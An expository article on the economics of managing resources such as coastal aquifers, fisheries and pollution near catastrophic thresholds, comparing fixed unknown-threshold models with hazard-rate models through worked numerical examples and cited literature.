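# Optimal management near unknown catastrophic thresholds and regime shifts

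## The problem: a stock, a benefit and a level that must not be crossed

Resource economics studies how fast to use things that nature replaces slowly or not at all. One branch deals with systems that can collapse. A fishery or a body of groundwater can yield a return year after year, then change abruptly for the worse when use reaches a certain level, called the threshold. Since the mid-1970s economists have asked how close to a threshold a sensible manager would go. This is hard to answer mostly because hardly anyone knows where the threshold is. The logic is easier to see when the manager does know, and a coastal aquifer contains every part of the problem.

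### The aquifer

An aquifer is a layer of rock, sand or gravel that holds water. Near a coast, fresh groundwater drains slowly towards the sea, and this flow holds the salt water back, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *Sea Level Rise and the Marshall Islands*. Wells catch some of that flow. If people pump water out faster than rain replaces it for long enough, the pressure drops and seawater enters the aquifer. Removing the salt can be difficult and expensive, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *Recharge and Saltwater Intrusion*. Some coastal areas inject fresh water through a line of wells to keep seawater out.

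In 1980, the USGS reported in *Seawater intrusion and potential yield of aquifers in the Soquel-Aptos area* that seawater had reached roughly half a mile inland at Soquel and Aptos, in Santa Cruz County, California. It put the potential yield of the larger of the two main aquifers at 4,400 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), but pumping had averaged about 5,400 since 1970. In its report for the water year 2024, the Mid-County Groundwater Agency said that some coastal water levels were still below the minimum meant to keep the sea out. Its modelling had indicated that saving water would not be enough, so the local water district was building a plant to purify wastewater and pump it underground.

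Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel, who worked out much of the theory in this field, used such aquifers as their example. If seawater enters gradually and managers can observe it, they can adjust the pumping in time. But Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, point out that seawater often intrudes abruptly, as soon as the fresh water falls below some level, so they treat intrusion as a single event.

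Other problems have the same structure. Some fish and other animal populations die out once their numbers fall below a critical minimum. Acid rain does limited harm to a lake until the water reaches a certain acidity, and then large numbers of fish and other creatures start to die. The Greenland ice sheet, a leading example in Liski and Salanié's *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026), may begin to melt much faster past some amount of warming. Clearing a forest for farmland shrinks the habitat of its species until the ecosystem collapses, possibly quite suddenly.

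The event may cause a one-time loss, such as the cost of flushing out the salt, or a regime shift, which is a lasting change in how the system behaves. For example, the fish may survive but breed more slowly.

### How far to go when nothing can go wrong

The first step is to find where the manager would stop if there were no danger. Let Q be the stock, the quantity that has accumulated. For the aquifer, Q is the water taken out and not replaced since the aquifer was full, so a higher Q always means seawater is closer to coming in. For pollution, Q is the amount of pollutant already in the lake or the air. The manager controls Q only through the flow, q, which is the rate at which Q changes. For the aquifer, q is pumping minus natural recharge, and for a pollutant, it is emissions minus natural decay. When q is zero, the stock stays constant, which economists call a steady state. In a steady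 state, people still pump from the aquifer, but only as much as the rain puts back.

Each year brings a net benefit u(q, Q). It rises with the flow q, because more water reaches fields and taps, and falls with the stock Q, because the pumps have to lift the water further. The manager discounts the future at a rate r, so a dollar next year is worth a little less to her than a dollar today. With r at 5 per cent, a cost of one dollar a year for ever is equivalent to a cost of 1/0.05, or 20 dollars, today.

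Now suppose she has been holding the stock at some level Q and considers taking out one extra unit of water, just once, before going back to q = 0. She gains u_q, the extra benefit per unit of extra flow. From then on the stock is one unit higher for good, which changes every later year's benefit by u_Q, a negative number. Discounting turns that endless series of small losses into u_Q/r. The net gain is

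g(Q) = u_q(0, Q) + u_Q(0, Q)/r,

where the zero is a reminder that both effects start from a stock at rest. If g is positive, the extra unit pays for itself and she should go further. If it is negative, she should let the aquifer refill. She has no reason to move only where g(Q) = 0, and that level is the no-event target, Q_N.

In an invented example, an aquifer's recharge is 10 million cubic metres a year whatever the water level. The first cubic metre users receive each year is worth $1.50 to them, and the value of each further one falls linearly to 50 cents for the ten-millionth. Pumping a cubic metre costs 10 cents when the aquifer is full, plus 0.1 cents for every million cubic metres of Q. One more cubic metre of Q then adds one cent a year to the total pumping bill forever, which has a present value of 20 cents at a 5 per cent discount rate.

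| Q (million m³) | Pumping cost per m³ | Gain now from one more m³ | Discounted later cost | g(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.20 | +$0.10 |
| 150 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.20 | +$0.05 |
| 200 | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 | 0 |
| 250 | $0.35 | $0.15 | $0.20 | −$0.05 |

The no-event target is 200 million cubic metres, but it varies considerably with the discount rate. At 4 per cent, the later cost rises to 25 cents and the target falls to 150 million. At 10 per cent, the target rises to 300 million.

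In their aquifer paper, Tsur and Zemel get the same condition, but they measure the water left in the ground and let recharge vary with the level. Their "evolution function" is g multiplied by −r, so the two are zero at the same point. The discount rate r doesn't always affect the target stock, though. In a worked example in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994), pumping costs the same at every water level and recharge grows as the aquifer empties. Without danger, the best plan is to pump at the constant rate at which the last unit of water is worth exactly what it costs to lift. The stock settles where recharge equals that rate, whatever the value of r.

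Liski and Salanié give conditions under which the target is unique and the stock moves steadily towards it. The main one is that extra flow becomes less attractive as the stock grows, so that g falls as Q rises and can cross zero only once. Without such a condition, the target may not be finite. For example, if the benefit is linear in both flow and stock, g is constant, and if it is positive, the manager would keep adding to the stock forever unless there were a threshold.

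On the best path, the stock never reverses direction. If it did, it would pass through the same level once rising and once falling, so the manager would be making opposite choices in identical situations. The stock also changes more slowly as it nears the target. In the invented aquifer, a manager who starts with Q at zero overdraws by about 1.7 million cubic metres in the first year, takes some 80 years to cover half the distance to the target, and never quite reaches it.

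### A threshold in a known place

Suppose now that the sea comes in if Q rises above a certain threshold, and that the manager knows the threshold. If it is above Q_N, the manager's plan doesn't change. The manager in the example would still stop at 200 million cubic metres if the threshold were 250 million.

A threshold at 150 million affects the best policy, because g is still positive there and the manager would otherwise continue past it. Tsur and Zemel show that she should go up to the threshold and stop. Triggering the event is never worthwhile, but neither is stopping short, since every unit before the threshold brings a gain without risk. On the way, she pumps somewhat less at each water level than she would if there were no threshold.

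How bad the event would be doesn't affect the best pumping plan. Suppose first that the event is final, so that the salt ruins the aquifer for good. With the stock held at 150 million, the users get water worth $10 million a year and pay $2.5 million to pump it. The net $7.5 million a year, for ever, is worth $150 million today, and crossing the threshold would lose all of it. Now suppose the manager can cure the event for $2 million, after which she must hold the stock where it is to avoid a second intrusion. Crossing then leaves her with $148 million instead of $150 million. This loss is much smaller, but she avoids both losses by the same policy of stopping before she crosses. She never pays the penalty, so its size doesn't affect her plan. In Tsur and Zemel's certainty case, this holds for any penalty above zero, whether the event is curable or final.

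The argument assumes that the stock may fall no further after the event. In *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* (2004), Tsur and Zemel note that one can drop this assumption if the penalty is large enough to deter the manager anyway. In the invented aquifer, suppose that the sea can come in only once, and that after paying for the cure the manager may carry on to her old target of 200 million. The extra water brings in money once, but pumping from the deeper aquifer costs half a million dollars more every year afterwards. Even with the best possible timing, she gains only about $180,000 in today's money, so any cure that costs more than this is enough to deter her. Above that minimum, the size of the damage makes no difference. Most real intrusions are probably well above it, given what the Santa Cruz managers have had to build.

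The result also depends on the kind of threshold. In *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, Margolis and Nævdal (2004) study a threshold where crossing only makes a catastrophe possible. The catastrophe may then strike at any time, and its probability grows with distance past the threshold. They ask when economics can justify a "safe minimum standard", the rule the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in 1952 for keeping species, water and other natural resources out of the zone where collapse becomes possible. Other economists had mostly defended the rule on grounds other than ordinary costs and benefits.

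With a line of this sort, the damage matters even though the manager knows exactly where the line is. In Margolis and Nævdal's pollution model, stopping at the line is best only if the yearly damage after a catastrophe exceeds the yearly cost of holding the stock there by a margin inversely proportional to how steeply the risk climbs just past the line. If the slope of the risk at the line is zero, no finite damage justifies stopping exactly there, and the manager should accept at least a little risk. A regulator doesn't need precise figures to apply this test, because lower bounds on the damage and the slope may be enough.

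### Measuring precaution

In these models, a manager is precautious if she holds the stock further from danger than the no-event target, and the size of the gap measures how precautious she is. Tsur and Zemel measure what they call the degree of prudence in much the same way, by how far the danger shifts the level at which the stock settles. With the threshold at 150 million cubic metres and Q_N at 200 million, precaution amounts to 50 million cubic metres of water left in the ground. If the threshold were at 120 million, it would be 80 million.

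Measured this way, precaution against a known threshold depends on the threshold's position and on ordinary costs and benefits. The result is 50 million cubic metres for both a final event worth $150 million and a cure worth $2 million.

That stops being true once the manager no longer knows where the threshold is. Diekert, who studies users sharing a resource, remarks that the exact position of a tipping point is almost always unknown. The manager can no longer go up to the edge and stop. If the event happens only when the threshold is crossed, she can still avoid it by going no further than she has already been, but each unit of Q beyond that has some chance of letting the sea in. Pannell (2012), in *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, compares her to someone walking on a hillside, and a manager who knows the threshold to someone walking towards a cliff. Each additional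 unit has an expected cost equal to the chance that it triggers the event multiplied by the damage, so a $150 million loss counts 75 times as much as an equally likely $2 million one.

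## The threshold exists but nobody knows where

Suppose the threshold sits at a fixed level that the manager doesn't know, and the event strikes as soon as the stock passes it. Economists first studied this problem as a question about how to eat a cake of unknown size, which Murray Kemp posed in a 1976 book on international trade theory. The cake stood for an exhaustible resource, such as an oil field whose owner learns how much it held only when it runs dry.

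### Kemp's cake

Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, sets the problem out as follows. Q is the amount eaten so far, q is the rate of eating, and u(q) is the pleasure it brings each year. F(Q) is the probability that the whole cake is no bigger than Q, so 1 − F(Q) is the probability that some is left after the eater has had Q. She chooses the plan that maximises

∫ e^(−rt) u(q) [1 − F(Q)] dt,

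which means that she values each future slice at its discounted worth times the chance that it will be there.

An impatient planner who knew the size of a reserve would consume a little less of it each year. Kemp found that her consumption need not fall when the size is unknown. In *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve*, Loury (1978) studied a planner who learns about the size only from how much she has consumed so far. Kumar credits Loury and Richard Gilbert with showing that she consumes at a constant rate if her beliefs about the size follow an exponential distribution. With such beliefs, she expects the same amount to be left however much she has already consumed.

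For example, suppose the pleasure is the square root of q and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Someone who knows that the cake measures 100 starts by eating 10 a year and cuts down by about a tenth every year. Someone with exponential beliefs about its size, with a mean of 100, eats 5 a year until the cake runs out, which takes 20 years on average. If the mean were 200, she would eat 10 a year, and by Kumar's formulas the cake would still last 20 years on average.

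Kemp's cake eater never has a reason to stop early. In Kumar's version, eating no cake gives no pleasure, so someone who stops eating for good is as badly off as someone who has run out. But a fishery or an aquifer keeps providing benefits after the manager stops drawing it down, so she has something to lose by going further.

Tsur and Zemel worked out the consequences of this in papers on endangered species, groundwater and global warming between 1994 and 1996. Their 2002 aquifer paper restates the theory. Liski and Salanié prove the main result under weaker assumptions and trace it to the 1994 paper.

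### Levels already reached are safe

From here on, F(Q) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below Q, and f(Q) is its density, the probability per unit of stock around Q. Suppose the manager starts at zero and thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20. If the stock reaches 10 and nothing happens, she knows the threshold isn't between 0 and 10. She then doubles the density over the remaining range, so she now thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 10 to 20. Economists call this update truncation. Her beliefs depend only on the highest stock so far, so if she let the stock fall back to 7, she would learn nothing more and could return to 10 without risk.

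The threshold hazard is the chance per unit of added stock that the next bit crosses the threshold, given that she hasn't crossed it yet:

h(Q) = f(Q) / (1 − F(Q)).

The numerator is the chance as she saw it at the outset. Dividing by 1 − F(Q) adjusts it for the fact that she has got this far. With the beliefs above, f is 1/20 and 1 − F is (20 − Q)/20, so h(Q) = 1/(20 − Q). That is 5 per cent per unit at the start and 10 per cent per unit at a stock of 10. (Tsur and Zemel write the hazard as f/F, because they measure the water left in the ground.)

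A manager who adds q units a year faces a yearly chance of h(Q) times q of crossing the threshold. If q is zero, the chance is zero, however high h is. She could hold the stock at 10 for a century with no risk of crossing.

The rest of the theory depends on the strong assumption that the manager learns immediately if she has crossed the threshold. This fails if the event can take years to appear after the crossing. Liski and Salanié think that instant learning fits most real situations "quite badly". It suits a sudden intrusion of seawater better than the melting of an ice sheet.

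### When to stop

Let D(Q) be the damage, the present value the manager loses if the event happens at Q. It equals the value of holding the stock at Q forever, minus the value of whatever she has left after the event. If she can cure the event, D is the cost of the cure. If the event ruins the resource, D is everything the resource would have earned at that level.

Now suppose that she has brought the stock to a new high of Q and considers adding a small amount ΔQ before stopping for good. Ordinary costs and benefits give her a net gain of g(Q)ΔQ, as before. Against this, there is a chance of h(Q)ΔQ that she crosses the threshold and loses D(Q). Her expected net gain is

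[g(Q) − h(Q)D(Q)] ΔQ.

Strictly, she collects the whole of the ordinary gain only if the event doesn't happen, but that correction is proportional to ΔQ squared and vanishes for small steps. She goes on as long as the bracket is positive, and stops where

g(Q) = h(Q)D(Q).

Checking the next small step is enough if the bracket crosses zero only once. Liski and Salanié ensure this by assuming that neither h nor D ever falls as the stock rises, and Tsur and Zemel simply assume a single crossing. If the manager thought the danger lay mainly in one narrow band, the next unit might not be worth its risk even though crossing the whole band was. She would then stop too early if she followed the rule.

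Kemp's eater fits the same rule. For her D is zero and g is positive, so she never stops. In an example about carbon budgets, Liski and Salanié change this by giving the uneaten cake a value of its own. The planner gets u₁ for each unit of carbon she uses, and u₀ a year as long as the climate stays intact. In the simplest case, the event comes without delay and she loses only the yearly u₀, so the damage is u₀/r. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a maximum B, she stops at B − u₀/(r·u₁). She therefore leaves more of the possible budget unused when she values an intact climate more relative to the carbon.

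The size of the damage now matters, which it didn't when the manager knew where the threshold was. In the invented aquifer, suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 400 million cubic metres. If the event costs $2 million to cure, she overdraws by up to about 190 million, nearly the no-event target of 200 million. If the event is final, she doesn't overdraw at all. The first extra cubic metre would bring her 20 cents, but the full aquifer is worth $180 million to her, so a 1 in 400 million chance of losing it has an expected cost of 45 cents.

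In Tsur and Zemel's aquifer model, the manager always draws the water down a little, even when the event is irreversible. A full aquifer has no room for recharge, so a manager who kept it full would earn nothing and has no income to lose by drawing it down.

### A worked example

Let g(Q) = 10 − Q and D = 50, with the threshold equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20. The manager starts at 0, and the no-event target is 10. Suppose also that she can move fast enough that discounting along the way is negligible, and that she stops immediately if the event occurs. Moving from 0 to 10 without any danger would be worth 50 in total, the same as the loss from the event.

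| Q | Gain from the next unit, g | Threshold hazard, h | Expected damage, hD | g − hD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.050 | 2.50 | +7.50 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.059 | 2.94 | +4.06 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.071 | 3.57 | +0.43 |
| 6.34 | 3.66 | 0.073 | 3.66 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.083 | 4.17 | −2.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.100 | 5.00 | −5.00 |

The exact stopping point is where 10 − Q equals 50/(20 − Q). This gives Q² − 30Q + 150 = 0, and the root below 20 is 15 − √75, or about 6.34. The chance that the threshold lies below that point is 6.34/20, or about 32 per cent.

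The manager accepts a one in three chance of catastrophe because she takes it on as a long series of small bets, each of which is in her favour until she reaches 6.34. At the start, for instance, she gains 10 per unit and risks only 2.5. The next table compares whole plans, counting gains only until the event happens.

| Planned stop | Chance of triggering the event | Expected gain | Expected damage | Net |
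|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15% | 23.7 | 7.5 | 16.2 |
| 6.34 | 32% | 37.5 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| 8 | 40% | 40.5 | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 41.7 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

If she stopped at 3 instead of 6.34, she would avoid 8.3 in expected damage but give up 13.8 in expected gain. Going on from 6.34 to 10 would add 4.2 to the expected gain but 9.2 to the expected damage.

This reasoning holds only if the loss of 50 includes everything that anyone would lose, and if the manager minds a 32 per cent chance of losing 50 no more than a certain loss of about 16. She also has to trust her probabilities, since different beliefs would move the stopping point, and not always towards caution. The size of the damage matters most. If it were 100, she would stop at 3.82 and run a 19 per cent risk. At 200 or more, she would never leave zero. So accepting a large chance of disaster is optimal here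 only because the disaster is fairly mild compared with the gains, and many of the events that people call catastrophes would be far worse.

### An interval instead of a point

Without danger, the manager raises the stock when g is positive and lowers it when g is negative, so she ends up at 10 from either side. With an unknown threshold, raising the stock beyond its previous high is risky, but lowering it is not. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only if g is greater than hD, which is true below 6.34. Lowering it is still worthwhile only if g is negative, which is true above 10. Between 6.34 and 10, the equilibrium interval, the best policy is to leave the stock where it is.

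Her decision therefore depends on the initial stock. If she starts at zero, she raises the stock towards 6.34. If she starts at 14, she knows that every level up to 14 is safe. She lets the stock fall to 10, exactly as she would if there were no threshold, because each unit of reduction near 14 saves her about 4 and carries no risk.

Now suppose she takes over at 8. She stays there, since another unit would bring in about 2 but cause expected damage of just over 4, while going back a unit would lose her about 2 and make her no safer. She is already perfectly safe at 8.

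Tsur and Zemel prove this by comparing the manager's problem with two simpler ones. In the no-event problem, the catastrophe cannot occur, and the best plan from a stock of 8 is to rise to 10. In the auxiliary problem, the expected damage depends on the current stock even while it is falling, as if lowering the stock could undo a risk already taken. The best plan from 8 is then to fall to 6.34. If the real manager let her stock fall, she would run no risk, so her plan would have to match the best no-event plan, which rises. If she let it rise, her plan would have to match the best auxiliary plan, which falls. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so her best plan is to keep the stock at 8.

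Both the final stock and the amount of precaution therefore depend on the starting stock. A manager who starts at zero ends up 3.66 short of the no-event target, one who starts at 8 ends up 2 short, and one who starts above 10 takes no precaution. If two aquifers have the same geology but previous owners overdrew one without triggering the event, its new owner has no reason to refill it to the level at which her more careful neighbour stops. Tsur and Zemel call this "hysteresis", a term from the theory of irreversible investment. In its narrower sense, the term means that undoing a change requires going back further than the point at which it happened.

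### A plan that never changes

The best path still never reverses under uncertainty. The manager wouldn't lower the stock and later raise it again, because she would learn nothing in between that could justify the opposite choice. Nor would she raise the stock to a new high and then lower it. She judged each added unit worth having despite the risk, so she has even less reason to give it up once she knows it is safe.

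Surviving also never gives the manager a reason to change her plan, so she could write all of it down on the first day. Her plan for what to do at 5 applies only if she gets there without an event, so it already takes that good news into account. (In Diekert's model of a shared resource, which has separate time periods, users who take this kind of risk take it only once.) Tsur and Zemel contrast uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about costs, demand or rainfall, where a manager can adjust as she learns more. Here, the only news she hasn't already planned for is the catastrophe itself, and by then it is too late to avoid it.

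If the event happens at a stock of 4, say, she takes the loss of 50 and stays at 4, at least when going further would bring on a second event. If it doesn't happen, she never learns where the threshold was. In Tsur and Zemel's aquifer model, she slows down as she approaches the planned level and never quite reaches it, so she never learns for certain that the level is safe.

If a hundred managers faced the worked example, each with her own threshold, about 32 would trigger the event. About 18 would avoid it by stopping, because their thresholds lie between 6.34 and the no-event target of 10. The other 50 could have reached 10 safely, so each would give up a gain of 6.7 unnecessarily. Neither the 68 managers who stop safely nor outsiders could tell which of these two groups a manager is in, so a long record without accidents is no evidence that she was too cautious.

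### Stocks that also move by themselves

So far, the stock has changed only when the manager changed it. Real aquifers also rise and fall with the rain, and fish populations have good and bad years. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) adds such random fluctuations. In a singular control problem, the decision-maker can act in sudden lumps as well as at a steady rate. Here the owner draws on a reserve for her own consumption, and the system tips when the remaining reserve falls to some unknown level. After that, she has only a poorer version of the resource to draw on.

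Her position now depends on the current reserve and the lowest reserve so far, m. She risks crossing the threshold, and learns more about where it is, only when the reserve falls below m. This is truncation again, except that a dry spell can now push the reserve to a new low even if she takes nothing, so she needs a buffer.

When a best policy exists, the owner takes nothing while the reserve lies between its record low, m, and a boundary, b(m), and takes whatever rises above b(m). The boundary tends to fall as the record low falls. After surviving a drought, she knows that lower reserves are safe, so she can hold less. Décamps and colleagues also show that she holds a smaller buffer than an owner who knows that the system will tip at exactly m, because her own tipping point may be well below m.

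If the reserve has always been high, she starts by drawing it down. In some cases, she should take the whole surplus at once. In others, no best policy exists, which happens when the poorer resource would call for a larger reserve than the level she is heading for. If she took everything at once, she might overshoot the tipping point and have less left than she would then want to keep. If she draws the reserve down continuously, she can stop the moment the system tips, but going slowly delays her income. She can get as close to the ideal as she likes by extracting at a high enough finite rate, but she can't reach it, because an instant drawdown risks overshooting.

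## Danger that continues at every level: the hazard-rate model

A manager who faces a fixed threshold can make herself safe at any time by holding the stock where it is, but this doesn't work if the event also depends on things that change on their own. A forest can burn in any dry summer, however long its owner has left it alone. Economists describe such dangers by a hazard rate, λ, which is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazard rate may depend on the stock, but it doesn't drop to zero when the stock stops changing.

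Cropper (1976) wrote an early paper on such dangers, *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*. In her model, a catastrophe cuts society's consumption to zero, either temporarily, as after a release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant, or permanently, as when a society accidentally uses up a resource that has no substitute. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, describe her model as having a threshold at an unknown location, while Tsur and Zemel credit her with introducing events that outside conditions help to trigger. These descriptions are compatible if the threshold moves. For example, if the weather sets a new critical level each year, independently of the last one, any given stock has some chance each year of being past it, and that chance is its hazard rate.

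### Fifty years at the same level

To find the probability that nothing has happened by a certain date, the manager adds up the hazard over time:

probability of surviving to time t = exp(−∫λ(Q)dt),

where the integral runs from today to t. Suppose she keeps the stock for 20 years at a level where the hazard rate is 0.5 per cent a year, and then for 30 years at a level where it is 2 per cent. The accumulated hazard is 20 × 0.005 + 30 × 0.02 = 0.7, so her chance of getting through all fifty years is e^(−0.7), or about 50 per cent.

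Now suppose she keeps the stock at the same level for the fifty years. She runs no risk if the threshold is fixed, but with a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of the event is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent.

If the threshold is fixed, the total risk depends on how high the stock goes, so raising it to a new high for a single day is as dangerous as keeping it there for good. In the hazard-rate model, the total risk depends on how long the stock stays at each level, so a single day at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year carries a risk of about 1 in 36,500.

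At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, a manager who has gone fifty years without an event still has a 39 per cent chance of one in the next fifty. Of a hundred managers who start at this rate, about 61 would get through the first fifty years, and about 24 of those would have an event in the next fifty. The survivors of the first period were lucky, and their aquifers are no safer than the others were. As Tsur and Zemel put it, conditions may be less favourable the next time.

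This results partly from assuming that she knows the hazard rate. If she had started out thinking it equally likely to be 1 per cent or zero, fifty quiet years would lower the probability she assigns to the 1 per cent rate from 50 to 38 per cent. Polasky and colleagues point out that the hazard-rate approach leaves out this kind of learning.

### Survival as a second stock

In the 1980s William Reed, a mathematician at the University of Victoria in Canada, showed how to compare plans for managing a resource without averaging each plan over every date on which the event could occur. Reed and Echavarría Heras, in *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, trace the method to a 1971 paper by Kamien and Schwartz about when to maintain and replace machines, and mention that another economist used it to model the behaviour of a thief.

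It works because only the date is random. Until the event, the stock moves exactly as planned, and afterwards the plan no longer applies. The manager therefore needs a single path, which says what to do as long as nothing has happened, and she can weight each year on it by the chance of getting that far. To do this she keeps track of a second quantity besides Q, the accumulated hazard y, which starts at zero and grows by λ(Q) a year. The chance of having survived is e^(−y), and she maximises

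∫ e^(−rt − y) [u(q, Q) + λ(Q)V(Q)] dt,

where V(Q) is the value of whatever the event would leave her. Nothing in this expression is random any more, so she can solve it with the ordinary mathematics of planning under certainty.

The accumulated hazard y appears next to rt, so it acts as an addition to the discount rate. Since λ depends on the stock, the manager partly chooses her own discount rate. Reed and Echavarría Heras also show that she loses the damage D(Q) for an extra unit of y, so she loses one per cent of the damage for an extra percentage point of accumulated hazard.

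### When the manager can repair the damage

Tsur and Zemel call these events exogenous. In their simplest case, each event costs a fixed amount D to put right, and afterwards the danger is the same as before. Holding the stock at Q then costs λ(Q)D a year on average, which has a present value of λ(Q)D/r. One more unit of stock raises this by λ′(Q)D/r, where λ′(Q) is the amount by which that unit raises the hazard rate. The manager stops where

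g(Q) = λ′(Q)D/r.

With a fixed threshold, the right-hand side was h(Q)D because an extra unit carried a risk only once. In the hazard-rate model, an extra unit raises the yearly risk for as long as she keeps it.

If the hazard rises with exploitation, the right-hand side is positive and she stops short of the no-event target, with a larger gap when D is larger. If the hazard is the same at every level, the right-hand side is zero and she goes all the way to Q_N, however large D is. Many events may occur over the years, but she would expect just as many at any other stock.

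The same rule explains why the equilibrium interval disappears. With a fixed threshold, the manager judged an increase by g − hD and a decrease by g alone, because going back made her no safer. With a hazard rate, removing a unit lowers the yearly risk by as much as adding it raised it, so she judges both directions by the same expression, which is zero only at isolated points.

In the earlier worked example, g(Q) was 10 − Q and D was 50, and the manager stayed put anywhere between 6.34 and 10. Suppose instead that each unit of stock adds 0.3 percentage points to the hazard rate, and that she discounts at 5 per cent. An extra unit adds 0.15 a year to expected damage, which is worth 3 today, so she stops at 7. She ends up there whether she starts at 0, 8 or 14. Two aquifers with the same geology should therefore end up at the same level even if a previous owner overdrew one of them. In *Pollution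 control in an uncertain environment* (1998), Tsur and Zemel find a single steady state of this kind for events that can recur. Other versions of the model may have several, and the best one can then depend on the starting stock.

### When the event takes everything

If the event ruins the resource for good, the income from it has a chance λ of ending each year. That income is worth as much as a permanent one discounted at r + λ, where r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent and a hazard rate of 1 per cent, a dollar a year is worth 1/0.06, or $16.67, instead of $20.

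If the hazard is the same at every level, the manager who takes out one more unit of water gains u_q now. The higher pumping costs will trouble her only as long as there is still an aquifer to pump from, so their present value is smaller than it would be without the danger. She stops where

u_q + u_Q/(r + λ) = 0,

which is further than Q_N. The danger makes her less cautious. Tsur and Zemel explain this by noting that she can't change the odds, so she takes what she can before the event comes. She can also make the loss itself smaller, since an aquifer she has already drawn down is worth less when she loses it.

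If the hazard also rises with the stock, an extra unit has a further cost, and her rule becomes

u_q + u_Q/(r + λ) = λ′(Q)W(Q)/(r + λ),

where W(Q) = u(0, Q)/(r + λ) is the value of holding the stock at Q under the risk. The higher discount rate on the left pushes her to go further, while the term on the right holds her back.

These rules produce very different results for the invented aquifer, whose no-event target was 200 million cubic metres. In the table, a "rising" hazard is zero when the aquifer is full and increases linearly to 1 per cent a year as the stock falls to 200 million.

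| What the event does | Hazard rate | Long-run stock (million m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $50 million each time | 1% at every level | 200 |
| Costs $50 million each time | Rising | 150 |
| Ruins the aquifer | 1% at every level | 233 |
| Ruins the aquifer | Rising | 65 |

The last two managers would both face a hazard rate of 1 per cent at 200 million, and both would lose everything if the event occurred, yet one overdraws more than three times as much as the other. The difference comes from how much of the danger each can avoid by holding back. If the hazard were already 1 per cent with a full aquifer and rose only to 1.1 per cent at 200 million, a manager would still go to about 227 million, well beyond the no-event target.

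The main application to pollution is Clarke and Reed's *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (1994), in which the risk of an irreversible catastrophe either stays constant or increases with pollution. Reed and Echavarría Heras summarise the results from a 1990 version. If the risk doesn't depend on pollution, the optimal levels of consumption and pollution are higher than without the risk, and the optimal charge on polluters is lower. If the risk rises with pollution and life after the collapse would be bad enough, pollution should be lower and the charge higher. Life after the collapse must be bad enough that the incentive to avoid it outweighs the extra discounting caused by the risk.

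Reed had found the same tension in fisheries, where stocks such as the California sardine and the Peruvian anchoveta have collapsed suddenly. In his model, the size of the hazard is a reason to leave fewer fish in the sea, since they may not survive to be caught later. The rate at which the hazard grows as the fish get scarcer is a reason to leave more. Either can win. (Polasky and colleagues get clearer answers for events that slow a stock's growth without destroying it.)

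The extra discounting can be very strong. In *The management of fragile resources*, Tsur and Zemel (2015) use a pollution model with a discount rate of 3 per cent and a hazard rate that reaches 20 per cent a year at the highest possible pollution. They measure damage in units of well-being, and a year of consuming all income provides 19 units more than a year of bare subsistence. If the event can recur, society should start to cut long-run pollution once each event does more than 11.2 units of damage, equivalent to losing about seven months of such consumption. If the event can happen only once and pollution may not rise any further afterwards, society should do nothing until the damage reaches about 660 units, which is more than the well-being gained from consuming all income for ever. At a 20 per cent hazard, a one-time event will probably come within a few years, and a small cut in pollution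 delays it only a little, whereas the same cut makes every later year safer if events recur.

### Which model fits a real case

The choice between the two models can therefore change the advice completely. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, base the choice on the source of the uncertainty. The fixed threshold is the right model if the trigger is fixed but unknown to the manager, while the hazard-rate model is right if the event also depends on random outside conditions, such as the weather that sets off a pollution-related disease.

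Seawater intrusion is their standard example of a fixed threshold. The rock and the pressure difference determine the water level at which seawater enters the aquifer, and the manager is uncertain about that level only because nobody has measured the underground flows well enough.

Forest fire is close to the opposite extreme. A stand that has gone fifty years without a fire can still burn next summer, and one that burns and grows back can burn again. The hazard may vary with the age of the trees and with how densely they grow, since a dense stand keeps more shade and moisture. It can also depend on what the owner does. In a model described by Reed and Echavarría Heras, the danger rises whenever she is thinning, however little she cuts, so she should thin as fast as she can in short bursts and not at all in between. If the hazard depends only on the age of the trees, she plans as she would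 without fire, but adds the hazard rate to her discount rate.

Random weather is compatible with either a fixed threshold or a hazard rate, because it can move either the stock or the threshold. A drought that lowers the water table moves only the stock, so a fixed threshold still fits. If shifting underground flows change the level at which the sea comes in, the manager can infer little about next year from last year's escape. Tsur and Zemel allow for this in their aquifer paper, where they mention flows of fresh and salt water as a possible outside trigger. So even an aquifer may need a hazard rate. A record of past intrusions in similar places would help the manager choose between the two models. A fixed threshold is plausible if nearly all the intrusions happened as the water reached a new low, but not if many happened at levels that had been safe for years.

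Economists have modelled climate change with both unknown thresholds and hazard rates. Tsur and Zemel, in *Accounting for global warming risks*, assume that an unknown level of pollution triggers the event, so they find an equilibrium interval. Reed and Echavarría Heras also start from unknown thresholds, with greenhouse gases as one example, but they call a hazard rate that rises with pollution "a simple way to model this". Using a hazard rate changes the problem, because it makes a constant level of pollution dangerous for ever. Some cases may contain both dangers. Boucekkine, Ruan and Zou (2024), in *Optimal behavior under pollution irreversibility risk and distance to the irreversibility thresholds*, combine a pollution level above which natural decay drops sharply with a random jump into an irreversible state.

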